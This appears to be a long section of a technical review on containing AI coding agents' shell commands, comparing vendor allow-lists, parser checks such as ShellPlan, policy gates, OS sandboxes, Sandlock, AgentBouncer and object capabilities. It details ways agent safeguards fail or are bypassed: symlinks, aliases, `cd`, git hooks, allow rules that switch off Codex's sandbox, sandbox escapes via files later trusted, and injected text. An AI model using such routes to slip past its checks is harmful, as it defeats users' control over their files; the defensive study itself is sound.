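Vendors promise less protection than the words "allow" and "deny" suggest. Anthropic's warning that its command rules aren't a security boundary is typical. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, automatic approval of terminal commands in the VS Code editor is "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Cursor's *permissions.json reference* has a similar warning about allow-lists, and an earlier version added that they were "not a security guarantee". So a command that gets past a rule doesn't break these vendors' promises. But a developer who clicks a button to allow a command may never have read the warnings in the documentation.

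The warnings also differ in how much they cover execution state. Microsoft lists parsing errors, differences between shells, and limited detection of file writes. Its list leaves out the search path, inherited variables and links, although Microsoft recommends a sandbox or container for risky work.

Anthropic says Claude Code asks before running a command that changes certain special variables, including the search path, even if the rest of the command only reads. If a command starts by setting a variable, an allow rule matches it only if the variable is on a built-in list of safe ones, but a deny rule matches whatever the variable is. Codex is more cautious with such commands. OpenAI says Codex doesn't try to split a script containing variables or wildcards into separate commands, so a rule for one program in it won't approve the whole script.

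Agents also treat aliases differently. PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, has built-in aliases, or short names, for many commands. Claude Code converts the common ones to full names before it applies a rule. According to Dev Leader's *The GitHub Copilot CLI Permission Model* (2026), GitHub's command-line agent matches PowerShell names as typed, so a rule for a command doesn't automatically cover its aliases. A developer who moves a deny rule from Claude Code to GitHub's agent could lose part of its protection without noticing.

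Promises and test results are hardest to compare for path rules. Anthropic lists a working-directory boundary on writes among Claude Code's built-in protections in Manual mode, in which the agent asks a person for approval. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Code's path restriction made no difference to harmful effects, but their trials ran automatically, so nobody could refuse an action. The restriction probably made no difference because several of the harmful steps in these tasks used helper programs. According to Anthropic's documentation, its file rules cover the agent's own tools and the file commands it recognises, but not a script that opens files itself.

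For Codex, the path restriction that Zhu and colleagues tested limits writing but not most reading. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for its users, warns that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on a computer, although OpenAI's documentation described this as configurable. The guide gives no details of the tests behind this warning, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since. Still, users who want to keep a file secret shouldn't assume that a limit on writing also prevents reading.

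Sometimes a rule doesn't apply at all. Microsoft notes that in some Copilot sessions, the agent can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it consults the user's rules, so a rule that requires approval may have no effect. In the Cursor forum thread *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, a reply apparently from staff confirmed that sandbox mode ignored the allow-list and that the settings screen was confusing. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company merged the two modes in May 2026.

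Outsiders often can't tell which protections an agent has. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten kinds of protection in 40 agents, using documentation and any available source code. In 112 of the 400 cases, they couldn't establish whether the protection existed or was on by default. Of the 205 protections they did confirm, 109 had to be switched on by users. The researchers recommend that vendors show the settings in force, which would let developers notice an inactive rule before relying on it.

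## How far can a stricter command check go?

Many of the failures in Li's tests came from checks that misread a command or accepted arguments they should have refused. A stricter check can fix both problems while still letting the agent use the shell language.

### The case for keeping command strings

A harness could replace the shell with narrow tools, each with separate fields for files and options. But someone would have to build and maintain a tool for every program a developer uses, while a single command string can already combine any of those programs. Existing agents also produce command strings, so a check that accepts strings can protect these agents without changing the model.

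There is some evidence that models work better this way. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's guide to one of its coding models, reports better performance when the shell tool takes a string than when it takes a list. It adds that dedicated tools work best when their names, arguments and output closely resemble those of the ordinary commands. OpenAI gives no figures. Models can evidently adapt, though, since OpenAI also found that providing a dedicated git tool and an instruction to use it completely stopped the model from running git in the terminal.

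The best argument for strings is that the misreadings come from two programs interpreting the same string, not from the strings themselves. Li's replacement check, ShellPlan, still uses a string but removes the shell.

### How ShellPlan runs a command

Suppose an agent in `calculator` proposes `grep -n total *.txt | sort`, which finds the lines containing "total" in the text files and sorts them. ShellPlan first translates the command into a typed plan, a tree with a labelled place for each program, argument, variable assignment and redirection (which sends a command's output to a file or takes its input from one). Here the plan has two commands joined by a pipe. ShellPlan supports only a small part of Bash, including pipes, wildcards, variables and nested commands. It requires program names to appear literally and escalates anything it doesn't support.

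Next, ShellPlan checks each command against the policy and a specification of the arguments the tool may take. It has specifications for 20 tools, including `grep`, `sort` and six read-only git subcommands. They list the permitted arguments, so `sort` can't use an option that writes a file or starts another program. ShellPlan repeats this check after it expands a pattern such as `*.txt`, since a file's name might look like an option.

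If the plan includes git, ShellPlan also reads the settings of the repository and any nested repositories. It continues only if every setting is on an allow-list, which excludes settings that name hooks, filters and other helper programs. While git runs, no other part of the pipeline may write a file through a redirection or run a program that has no specification.

ShellPlan then asks the kernel to start `grep` and `sort` directly, with the arguments it has checked.

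ShellPlan applies a further check to redirections. Under a read-only policy, a command can redirect output only to `/dev/null`, a special file that discards it. If the policy allows writing in the workspace, ShellPlan checks the target in advance and again as it opens the file. It starts from the workspace directory and opens one directory at a time, refusing symbolic links, much as Garfinkel recommended after his experience with Janus. It then opens the final file and erases its contents only after confirming that it is an ordinary file with no extra hard links.

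Li tested this by attempting 1,000 writes while another process kept swapping a directory for a link to a place outside the workspace. None of the writes landed there, but 741 attempts ended in errors that ShellPlan didn't handle, so the test is better evidence of safety than of reliability.

### Two theorems and their assumptions

Li proves two theorems about this design. The single-interpretation theorem covers what ShellPlan itself starts. If ShellPlan can't translate a string, or the plan fails the advance checks, it runs none of the commands and opens none of the redirection targets. It may run only a fixed set of read-only probes, such as the one that lists git's settings. If the plan passes, every process ShellPlan starts directly is either a command from the plan or one of those probes, and no part of the string reaches a shell.

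This theorem doesn't cover what a program does after it starts. If an inherited environment variable made the loader add a malicious library to `grep`, ShellPlan would still have started the right program with the right arguments, and the theorem would still hold.

The effect-containment theorem goes further. It covers plans that use only the specified tools, and it needs two assumptions:

- The inherited environment is trustworthy, as are the programs and configuration files outside the workspace.
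- Each tool behaves as its specification describes.

Under these assumptions, every process is a command from the plan, a probe, or a helper chosen by trusted configuration. Apart from files written by those helpers, the only files written are approved redirection targets, temporary files made by `sort`, and git's index, which some read-only git commands refresh. The theorem doesn't limit which files a program may read.

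The most important assumption is that the environment can be trusted. The proof does not cover a search path, loader variable or home directory that was already unsafe when the agent started, or a hostile file of variables that the harness loads from the project. In a trial with Codex CLI, Li ran ShellPlan in a fresh process with a cleaned environment and an account with few rights. This helps make the assumption true, although a clean environment causes the compatibility problems described earlier.

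Li tested the assumption about tools on one set of installed versions. For all 1,213 options, ShellPlan matched the tool on whether the next word belonged to the option. An earlier round had found nine mismatches. In 765 traced runs, none of the 85 git settings on the allow-list started an unexpected program. A future version of a tool could change what an existing option does, but ShellPlan would escalate a new option until somebody added it to the specification.

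A proof about a design doesn't guarantee that the code follows the design. Li's reviews found 15 faults in one version of ShellPlan and 18 in the next, and 14 of the 33 affected security. The final version still has a known gap. When the policy allows workspace writes, ShellPlan can fail to recognise a directory that holds git's own records if parts of it are symbolic links. In a follow-up test, ShellPlan's other checks kept this gap from letting git run any hook.

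### What it stops and what it costs

ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 test commands that broke the read-only policy, and none of another 207 that came from red-teaming, in which models searched for ways past it. Li also gave ten models 9 attack tasks and 10 harmless tasks each, under four arrangements:

| Check | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Median checking time per task |
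|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | none |
| Roo Code's check | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| A language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6.06 s |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

With only 90 trials, zero successes is compatible with a true rate of about 4%, and Li designed both the check and the tests.

Weaker models accounted for most of the drop in completed harmless tasks. With ShellPlan, six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks, as they did without a check. The four smaller models completed 18 of their 40 harmless tasks, compared with 33 without a check. The test was deliberately hard on ShellPlan, because 40 of the 100 harmless tasks specified shell features it doesn't support and nobody was available to approve escalated commands. The agents still finished 25 of those 40 by rewriting the command or using another tool.

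Part of ShellPlan's success comes from a policy that forbids nearly all file changes. When Li allowed writes in the workspace, ShellPlan admitted only 2 of 20 commands that changed ordinary project files under one policy and 4 of 20 under another. That may be acceptable for an agent with its own editing tool, but a developer who expects the agent to move and delete files from the shell would see many prompts.

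A tool that replaces the shell must also reproduce its behaviour. ShellPlan's results matched Bash's exactly in 343 comparisons taken from recorded agent runs. But in a separate collection of commands, it ran one nested command without the input that Bash would have supplied. Nothing dangerous happened, but the output was wrong and an agent would have had no warning.

### Why changing directory defeated it

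Li also replayed 12 recorded runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. ShellPlan admitted none of the 108 read-only steps in those runs, because it escalates `cd` and all 345 commands began by using `cd` to change to the repository's directory.

The habit probably comes from the agent's instructions. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) reprints a description of the OpenHands shell tool, which tells the agent to use `cd` to reach the correct directory before running a command.

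`cd` changes no files, but it changes the execution state for the rest of the command. In `cd website && grep -n total notes.txt`, grep reads `notes.txt` in `website`, so a check that kept using the starting directory would look for the file in the wrong place. If the command ran git instead of grep, the check could inspect one repository's settings and then let git use another's.

To handle this, a check has to work out d′, which may depend on symbolic links. It also has to consider whether `cd` succeeds. If the commands are joined by `&&`, `grep` runs only when `cd` succeeds, but after a semicolon it runs either way, so a check that approves the whole plan in advance has to find `grep` acceptable in both directories. A directory change inside a pipeline normally affects only its own part, because Bash runs the parts in separate processes. Escalating `cd` avoids all these cases, but it makes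 ShellPlan almost useless for an agent that changes directory every time.

Li suggests tracking the working directory in the plan and writing a specification for `nl`, a program that numbers lines. Across all 60 recorded runs, `cd` and `nl` accounted for 198 of the 221 read-only steps that ShellPlan escalated. If both additions worked and nothing else in those commands caused an escalation, ShellPlan would admit 96% of read-only steps, up from 61%. The gain could be smaller, since a command may contain another unsupported feature after the `cd`.

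A simpler remedy is to take the directory out of the command text. OpenAI's shell tool has a separate field for the working directory, with instructions for the model to always set it and avoid `cd`. The harness can then open that directory, check it and start the command there. But the harness still has to resolve the path in the field, and a script can still change directory while running.

### Tracking state between commands

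A change to the working directory can also persist after a command ends. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process but keeps a changed directory for the next one if it is inside the project or another directory the user has added. Otherwise, Claude Code returns to the project directory and notes this in the result. If Ana's agent changes to `website` in one command, a later `npm test` runs there.

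Claude Code captures the aliases and functions from the user's startup file when the session begins and applies them to every command, though it doesn't carry over variables that a command exports. So aliases can matter even for an agent that starts a new process for each command.

Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, describes an application that keeps one Bash process alive, so both the working directory and the variables persist between commands. A check designed for Claude Code would start from the wrong variables in such an application, so anyone writing a check needs to know exactly what state the harness keeps.

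A stricter check could try to predict these changes for whole sequences of commands. Shseer, a tool for finding bugs in shell scripts, already does something similar. According to *Caruca* (2025), it analyzes how a script would change the state of the shell and the file system to find bugs such as the accidental deletion of a system directory. Shseer needs a specification for each command that gives the conditions for success and the resulting changes. Caruca derives these specifications by recording a command's system calls and comparing the files before and after it runs. This method could extend a check well beyond 20 tools, but a recording covers only what the command did under the conditions tested.

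### Commands that run a project's own code

No fixed specification can describe `npm test`, because each project defines what the command runs. ShellPlan can allow chosen npm subcommands, but Li excludes npm, `make` and the Python test runner pytest from the effect-containment theorem. In the recorded runs, under a policy that also allowed pytest, ShellPlan admitted 398 steps. Of these, 44 had effects the policy prohibited, and all 44 were pytest runs. The `calculator` and `website` problem therefore remains even with a perfect parser and a trustworthy environment.

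In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) get the missing information by running the command first. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated container, then runs the command there while recording what it does. A language model compares a short report of the effects with the user's request, and Caper then keeps the result or restores the snapshot. Because the command runs only once, any effects Caper keeps are the ones the model judged.

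Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool in the project secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of these. But Caper can undo only changes inside the container, so it blocks outside network access. Its language model can also still misjudge the report.

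### A gate that judges files instead of words

Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, describes a command check in which the gate, the component that makes the decision, never reads shell text. Another component turns each command into a record of the action, its arguments and the files its paths lead to. If the command names a program by path, the record also includes a digest of the program's contents. This second component marks pipelines and nested commands as undecidable, so it handles less of Bash than ShellPlan does. An agent can also avoid shell syntax by submitting a typed request with absolute paths.

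The gate has different rules for different zones of the file system, and it follows symbolic links before deciding which zone a file is in. For Ana's `theme/logo.png`, it would use the rules for her shared directory, even though the path appears to lead into `website`.

An approval is a credential that permits one action once. It covers the action, the full list of arguments, the paths, a digest of the contents, and each file's device and inode numbers, which together identify a file on disk regardless of its name. If someone repoints a link after the approval, the numbers no longer match and the credential no longer works. The numbers also change when a text editor saves a file by replacing it, so harmless edits can force a new approval.

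*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) explains why the credential covers so much. The first version of the gate, tested on Windows, checked that the request was unchanged but did not check the script, so a script could change between approval and execution. Checking the file's contents again just before execution raised the share of such tampering the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Making approvals single-use raised the share of reused approvals it blocked from 77.8% to 100%. Even so, 30.8% of 117 attempts to disguise a forbidden action succeeded. Adding an operating-system sandbox reduced that figure to 7.7%, but the combined system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

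On Linux, Jing ran 65 test scripts with and without the gate, which was meant to stop 57 and allow the other 8. Forbidden effects occurred in 25 scripts without the gate and in none with it, and the gate let all 8 harmless scripts run. An AppArmor profile with the same policy failed to prevent 8 of the 25 forbidden effects, partly because a profile that grants access to an area can't stop a program from destroying that area. The tests are few, they share one set of files, and their author also wrote the gate, so the result can't be generalized to all shell commands.

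To check the tests, Jing made 50 deliberate changes to the gate's code, and the tests detected 46. One of the four they missed made the gate normalize the text of a declared path instead of following its links. No test declared a path containing a link, so the tests would have missed a mistake much like the one behind Claude Code's two symbolic-link flaws.

The results also depended on the state of the disk. When a test disk was damaged, the gate could not detect that two paths led to the same file, and its score fell from 61 out of 61 to 59 because it allowed two forbidden actions. The score recovered when Jing restored the disk. This was a fault in the experiment, but it shows that the reliability of a check that looks up real files depends on the state of the file system.

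Two of the gate's limits matter especially for execution state. It checks each statement separately, so a search path set in one statement doesn't affect how it checks the next. It also can't resolve a bare name such as `python`. Jing leaves that lookup to the operating system, so the gate can identify a program by a digest of its contents only when the command gives a path and somebody maintains a list of known programs. The gate also covers only files, so it can't check what a command sends over a network.

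### How close do these designs come to capabilities?

ShellPlan comes closest when it redirects output. It opens a file, checks it and gives the program a descriptor for that same file, so the program can write without looking up the path again. This is very close to what Hardy wanted for the compiler's debugging output.

Jing's credential also resembles a capability in that it permits a particular action on a particular file. But the permission is separate from the reference to the file. The credential controls whether the program starts. The program then opens the paths in its arguments with the rights of the account it runs under, without needing the credential. With an object capability, the program could reach the file only through the reference it held.

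Both designs still depend on ambient state:

| | ShellPlan | Jing's gate |
|---|---|---|
| Which program a bare name starts | inherited search path, but never a file in the workspace | left to the operating system |
| Working directory | inherited; a change escalates | set by the component that runs the command |
| Variables | inherited and trusted | changes in earlier statements not considered |
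| Rights of the running program | those of its account | those of its account |

A careful harness could improve the first three rows by supplying a clean environment, a fixed search path and an already opened working directory. It can't improve the last row by checking commands more strictly, because after a `grep` of `notes.txt` passes either check, `grep` can still open every file that its account can read. ShellPlan's specifications are good evidence that a well-known tool won't write anywhere it shouldn't, but they provide no such evidence about a test script that a stranger has just added to the project.

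## Does an operating-system sandbox make the check unnecessary?

In a sandbox, the operating system limits what a program such as `grep` can read, write or contact after it passes a command check, regardless of the command.

### Judging the access instead of the command

A command check decides before anything runs. In a sandbox, the kernel decides each time a program requests a file or a connection, and for a file it first works out where the path leads. Suppose Ana's sandbox lets the agent's commands write only inside `website`. If a program tries to write through the `theme` link, the kernel follows the link to the shared directory and blocks the write, whether the path came from the command, a configuration file or a script.

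Many of the problems in earlier sections then do less damage:

| What goes wrong | Result when commands can write only in `website` |
|---|---|
| A link in the project leads to a file elsewhere | the kernel refuses the write |
| `python` or a pager setting starts an unexpected program | the program runs but can change files only in `website` |
| The agent clears `build` in `calculator` by mistake | the kernel refuses |
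| The agent clears the wrong folder inside `website` | the files are lost |
| A program reads a private file elsewhere | the read succeeds, unless the sandbox also limits reading |

The limits also apply to programs that a command starts. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, git, package managers and test runners inherit Codex's boundaries. This helps with `npm test`, although the project's script can still do anything those boundaries allow.

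An agent that enforces file rules only in its own code lacks this protection. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied OpenClaw and three similar general-purpose agents. All four controlled file access and processed input at the same privilege level, so the code that handled untrusted text wasn't separated from the code meant to contain its effects.

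### Namespaces, Landlock and Seatbelt

One way to confine a process on Linux is to put it in a namespace. Containers are built from namespaces. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* explains that processes in a namespace appear to have their own copy of a resource that the whole system normally shares. Debian lists namespace types for mounts, networks, process numbers and user identities, among others. A sandbox can use a mount namespace that leaves out Ana's private directories, so that paths to them don't resolve, and a network namespace with no outside connection.

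Codex creates its namespaces on Linux with a program called bubblewrap. It uses the first copy it finds on the search path, so, like ShellPlan, it relies on the developer's environment being trustworthy.

Codex also uses Landlock, a Linux security module that lets an ordinary process limit itself without administrator rights. In *Landlock*, Salaün (2026) describes the module's goal as the "restriction of ambient rights". The process chooses which kinds of file access to restrict and lists the directories where each kind is still allowed. The kernel refuses those kinds of access everywhere else. Child processes inherit the limits and can add more, but can't remove any.

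A process creates a file rule by supplying a descriptor for a directory it has already opened, so the rule applies to that directory and not to another one that somebody later puts at the same path. An ordinary process must also give up the ability to gain rights by running set-user-ID programs. Salaün warns that such a program could become a confused deputy if it ran with extra rights inside limits it wasn't designed for.

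Newer versions of Landlock can restrict network ports, connections to local services and the use of namespaces, as well as file access. Its network rules specify ports, not destinations, so a rule that lets a program reach a package registry also lets it reach other servers on the same port. Landlock can't yet restrict changes to a file's permissions or owner, and its file limits don't apply to files the process opened before the limits took effect.

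Permission for a directory also covers everything below it. Ana can't allow `website` and then exclude `website/secrets.env` with another rule. She would have to move that file or grant access to the other files and folders separately.

On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, the operating system's built-in sandbox. A Seatbelt profile can restrict files, network connections and access to system services. It can start by refusing everything or by allowing everything. A profile that starts by allowing everything has the same weakness as a deny list, because its author has to think of every dangerous feature in the operating system. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that Google's Antigravity used a profile of this kind and that it left a way to run programs outside the sandbox.

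### The allow rule that switched off the sandbox

The best evidence for sandboxes comes from ParseGap. In Codex's read-only sandbox, without any allow rules, Li ran the 55 commands that misuse features of permitted tools. None of them made a lasting change to a file, and neither did the 33 attacks from advisories or the 28 commands that would otherwise alter files in the workspace. Li measured only lasting file changes in these tests, so a command could still have started an unexpected program or read a private file.

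Codex also has a mode that allows writing in the workspace. In this mode, the sandbox protected git's own records in all eight tests that targeted them, and it allowed all 20 ordinary file changes, as intended. None of the 968 attacks built from templates changed the monitored locations outside the workspace.

Li then combined read-only mode with allow rules for common inspection tools. A matching rule switched the sandbox off, which removed the protection in 39 of the 55 cases in the version tested, 0.171.0. Li confirmed this in ten live trials with two models. The prohibited effect occurred in every trial, and Codex never started the sandbox.

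Li calls this a defect, but it matches OpenAI's documentation, which defines "allow" as running a command outside the sandbox without prompting. OpenAI says in *Running Codex safely* that it uses such rules for its own engineers' common harmless commands, so that Codex can work quickly. Some useful commands need to leave the sandbox, such as viewing a proposed change on GitHub, which requires network access.

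Li is right about the design, even if OpenAI documented it. A developer who chooses read-only mode and then allows a tool for inspecting files probably doesn't expect that tool to be able to write anywhere. But the rule that allows the tool determines both whether Codex should interrupt the developer and what the command can access. Li concludes that approval must never relax confinement. If a command needs more access, such as a connection to one server, the developer could grant that separately and leave the other limits in place.

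### Authority inside the boundary

Authority is still ambient inside the sandbox. A formatter, a compiler and a stranger's test script can all write to any file in `website`, not just the one each was supposed to change. A sandbox around Hardy's compiler would have had to include the directory with the statistics file, which also held the billing file. Capsicum, a capability-based sandbox discussed in the next section, addresses this by having programs access files through descriptors they have been given.

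A sandbox also doesn't prevent destructive changes inside its boundary, as Jing's AppArmor test showed. Codex has a built-in check for dangerous commands, but it classified 27 of Li's 28 workspace commands as safe to run without asking. Ana could recover committed work because the sandbox protects git's records, but she could lose anything she had written since her last commit.

A sandboxed program that can read private files and use the network can send those files to somebody else. OpenAI therefore turns the network off by default in Codex's workspace-write mode. This would block an upload whether a script started it or the model asked for it directly, but it would also block package downloads. When Zhu and colleagues blocked the network in their benchmark, useful work fell noticeably.

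### Files that a program outside later trusts

A sandbox limits a process, but the files the process writes remain after it ends. Ana's agent might edit the test entry in `package.json`, as she asked. When she later runs `npm test` in her own terminal, the new script runs with all her rights. Code editors add to the problem because they automatically read project settings and start helper programs.

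In July 2026, Pillar Security reported sandbox escapes and bypasses in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen and colleagues found that in almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their products. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google downgraded the two Antigravity findings because it considered them hard to exploit, and didn't patch them.

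Google reasoned that an attacker would first have to trick the user or get them to trust a malicious repository. That makes an attack harder, but developers often download and open unfamiliar projects. The sandbox still stops immediate damage outside the project, and it may give the developer a chance to inspect the changes before anything else uses them. Pillar, which sells software to monitor this kind of handover, therefore goes too far when it says that such an agent "was never sandboxed in the first place".

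Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same limits as the agent where possible. They also want the agent to ask before it changes a file that can trigger execution, and want tools to record whether a person, the repository or the agent created each file. Asking before such changes requires a list of the files that can trigger execution, which will be hard to keep complete. Limiting the helper programs is more robust because it doesn't depend on recognising the file.

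The harness itself may run outside the sandbox. Li found that the startup program chosen by a project's git configuration ran outside Codex's sandbox, even though the workspace was untrusted and in read-only mode.

### Sandlock: different limits for each command

Starting a container can be slow for an agent that runs dozens of short commands. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a lighter sandbox that needs no administrator rights. It uses Landlock and a kernel filter on system calls to enforce fixed rules, such as which directories a command may read. A separate supervisor process handles decisions that depend on what the program does, such as which server it contacts.

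The supervisor has to avoid the races that Watson found in system-call wrappers. When a program tries to connect to a server, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself using that copy, so the program can't substitute another address after the check. Sandlock leaves file paths to Landlock. If a user wants to inspect a new program's arguments, the supervisor first pauses every process that could alter them, and it doesn't start the program if it can't pause them all.

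Wang and Zheng don't treat a program's name as a security boundary, because hostile code can rename or reimplement a tool. The name can still be a useful signal. For example, when the supervisor detects that the test runner has started, it could withdraw the network access that the installation step needed.

Sandlock can also give each program in a pipeline different rights. For example, one program could read private data without network access and pass a summary to a second program that can use the network but can't open the data. These rights don't limit what the first program writes into the pipe, so if it is compromised, it could still put a secret in the summary.

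In the evaluation, all ten checks of file access, network access and resource limits gave the expected result. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's startup, and running a trivial command in Docker, a common container system, took about 44 times as long. The database program Redis handled about 75,000 write requests per second with or without Sandlock. When the supervisor had to handle each small network message, a typical round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a language model.

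The ten checks show that the rules work as configured, but they are weak evidence that Sandlock would resist a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng also assume that the kernel, the supervisor and the agent's own program are trustworthy. They recommend using a small virtual machine when hostile users share a computer. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and won't run with weaker protection on an older kernel. Python, Node and two common build and test tools worked once they had access to their temporary directories, but Wang and Zheng haven't yet tested a wide range of software.

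### AgentBouncer: judging individual system calls

Sandlock's user still has to decide what each command needs. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) leave the difficult decisions to a language model. Their system intercepts a program's requests to open files, start programs, manage processes or use the network, and decides on each before it takes effect.

AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier decision on the same request, then consults a general list of 60 permissions, and then checks whether the model has already approved a wider area, such as a temporary folder. If none of these decides the request, the model receives it along with the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason, and judges whether the request is necessary and whether it is safe. A refused request fails with an ordinary permission error, and the program can often continue.

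This detects effects that aren't visible in the command text. In one test, a tool whose stated purpose was only to check a proposed code change also tried to delete a system file. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent finished its task.

Joos and Pradel tested 340 attacks against one coding agent and measured how many programming tasks it solved when there was no attack:

| Protection | Basis of the decision | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack |
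|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec | fixed rules about tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Drift | comparison of tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% |
| AgentSentinel | events after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | requests before they take effect | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | only the 60 fixed permissions | 0% | 8.2% |

Drift missed every attack hidden in a tool, a planted script or the repository's code, because the calls themselves looked harmless. AgentSentinel could observe more, but it stops a process only after the event, and by then 24 attacks had already taken full effect.

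Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer were steps that weren't clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. A more serious weakness is that the model is shown which file a program is trying to change but not the new contents. Of 20 attempts to add malicious code to a file that new shells read, 5 succeeded. Joos and Pradel also note that the model may not recognise code that becomes harmful only when an automated job runs it later. Even this detailed checking can therefore miss a harmful change to a file that another program later reads or runs.

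Because AgentBouncer saves approvals, it may let a script start even if somebody has changed it since the model approved it, though it still checks any new requests the script makes. Saved approvals of all kinds accounted for 2 of the 36 successful attacks. Joos and Pradel assume that the kernel, the installed system tools and the model's provider are trustworthy, and that the user's own task is legitimate. But injected text can still reach the model through the task description. Attacks that used this route succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the others.

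### The cost to useful work

AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and $0.0036 in model fees to an average task that otherwise took a minute. The delay would have been far longer without the fixed permissions and remembered decisions, which left only about eight of a typical task's 28,167 decisions to the model. The extra time matters little when an agent works overnight, but a developer waiting for a small change would notice it.

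Fixed limits are more useful than they look in the last row of the table. The 60 permissions didn't include writing to the repository, so the agent couldn't save its changes there. An ordinary sandbox that allows writing in the project would let it save them. The result does show that the usefulness of a fixed limit depends heavily on where the boundary is set. A boundary wide enough for every task will also allow changes that most tasks don't need, such as edits to the user's shell settings.

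A sandbox can also save time, because Codex doesn't have to ask about routine work inside it. Developers see fewer prompts and may pay more attention to those that remain. OpenAI gives no figures for this benefit.

A sandbox can be awkward to set up because some Linux distributions restrict the namespaces that bubblewrap needs. OpenAI recommends an AppArmor profile that lets bubblewrap use them, but also explains how to turn off the restriction for the whole computer. Turning it off would remove a protection for every other program too.

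With a working sandbox, Ana could stop approving each `grep` and most test runs. She would still want a check on requests to leave the sandbox, commands that delete uncommitted work, and edits to files that her editor or terminal will run later.

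## What would an object-capability tool interface change?

If Ana runs a formatter to tidy one stylesheet, an object-capability interface would let the formatter write to that stylesheet and nothing else, even within `website`. The harness would have to pass the formatter the file itself instead of the file's name.

### Passing a name or passing a file

Unix programs already receive files both by name and as open descriptors. Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) compares two commands that copy a file. In `cp notes.txt copy.txt`, `cp` receives two strings and opens the files they name, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. With `cat < notes.txt > copy.txt`, the shell opens both files and gives `cat` the descriptors, so `cat` can make the same copy without looking up either name.

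Unix runs both `cat` and `cp` with all the user's rights. A system could take most of those rights away from `cat` without breaking it, but `cp` would fail if given the name of a file it couldn't open.

### Four ways to obtain a reference

Miller builds on a model that Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed in 1965. Running programs, files and services are all objects, and they affect one another only by sending messages over references. Each reference is an object capability, like the one Hardy wanted for the compiler's output file, so a program can't make one out of a number or a string. It can obtain one in only four ways:

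| Way | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | the program holds the reference from the start | the harness starts with Ana's project directory |
| Parenthood | the program creates the object | the formatter creates a scratch file |
| Endowment | the program's creator supplies the reference | the harness starts the formatter with the stylesheet |
| Introduction | a program that can reach both objects sends one a reference to the other | the harness sends the running formatter a second file |

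In an object-capability interface, a global name, such as an absolute path, doesn't give access by itself. Miller uses the term "magic name" for a name in a program's code that gives the program authority nobody passed to it. Java fails his test because of such names. Someone who loads untrusted Java code can't withhold certain system classes, and some of those provide authority. His own language, E, also accepts a few magic names, which he considers mostly harmless. On Ana's computer, every absolute path works like a magic name, because any program she runs can use it.

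These rules make it possible to set limits on what a program can do without reading its code. Miller distinguishes permission, which is direct access, from authority, which includes effects achieved through other programs. If the formatter can't write to a file but can ask a helper that writes whatever it receives, the formatter has authority to write to the file. Its eventual authority, EA, depends on how every program involved behaves, so calculating it exactly is impractical. Two larger sets are easier to work with:

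EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

TA depends only on who holds which references and assumes that every program will misuse them. This is too pessimistic here, because the harness holds references to both the formatter and `secrets.env` and could introduce them. BA takes the known behaviour of some programs into account. Ana can rely on the harness to pass on only what its code says, and assume the worst about the formatter. If `secrets.env` is outside BA, the formatter can't reach it, whatever its code does. (Miller leaves out covert channels, such as signals hidden in the timing of operations.)

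A command check, by contrast, has to estimate Eff(s, σ), the effect of one command in one state. The BA limit depends only on the references the harness has handed out and on the harness working correctly, not on the command's text or variables.

### Passing on less, and taking it back

A program that holds a capability can pass on a weaker version of it, which is called attenuation. Suppose the harness can read and write `styles.css`, but a style checker should only be able to read it. The harness creates an intermediary that forwards read requests and refuses write requests, and gives the checker a reference to it. The checker can't bypass the intermediary because it has no reference to the file itself. Duffy (2015) points out in *Objects as Secure Capabilities*, an account of Microsoft's experimental operating system Midori, that designers can make capabilities as fine or as coarse as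 they wish.

Taking a capability back is harder, since a reference normally lasts as long as its holder keeps it. Miller uses a pattern that Redell published in 1974 to answer some researchers who concluded that capability systems couldn't support revocation. The harness creates an intermediary, called a caretaker, that forwards requests only while a switch is on. It gives the formatter the caretaker and keeps control of the switch. Once the formatting is done, the harness turns the switch off, and any further requests fail. The formatter has then lost its authority over the file, but it still holds the same reference, so an analysis that only counts permissions would show no change.

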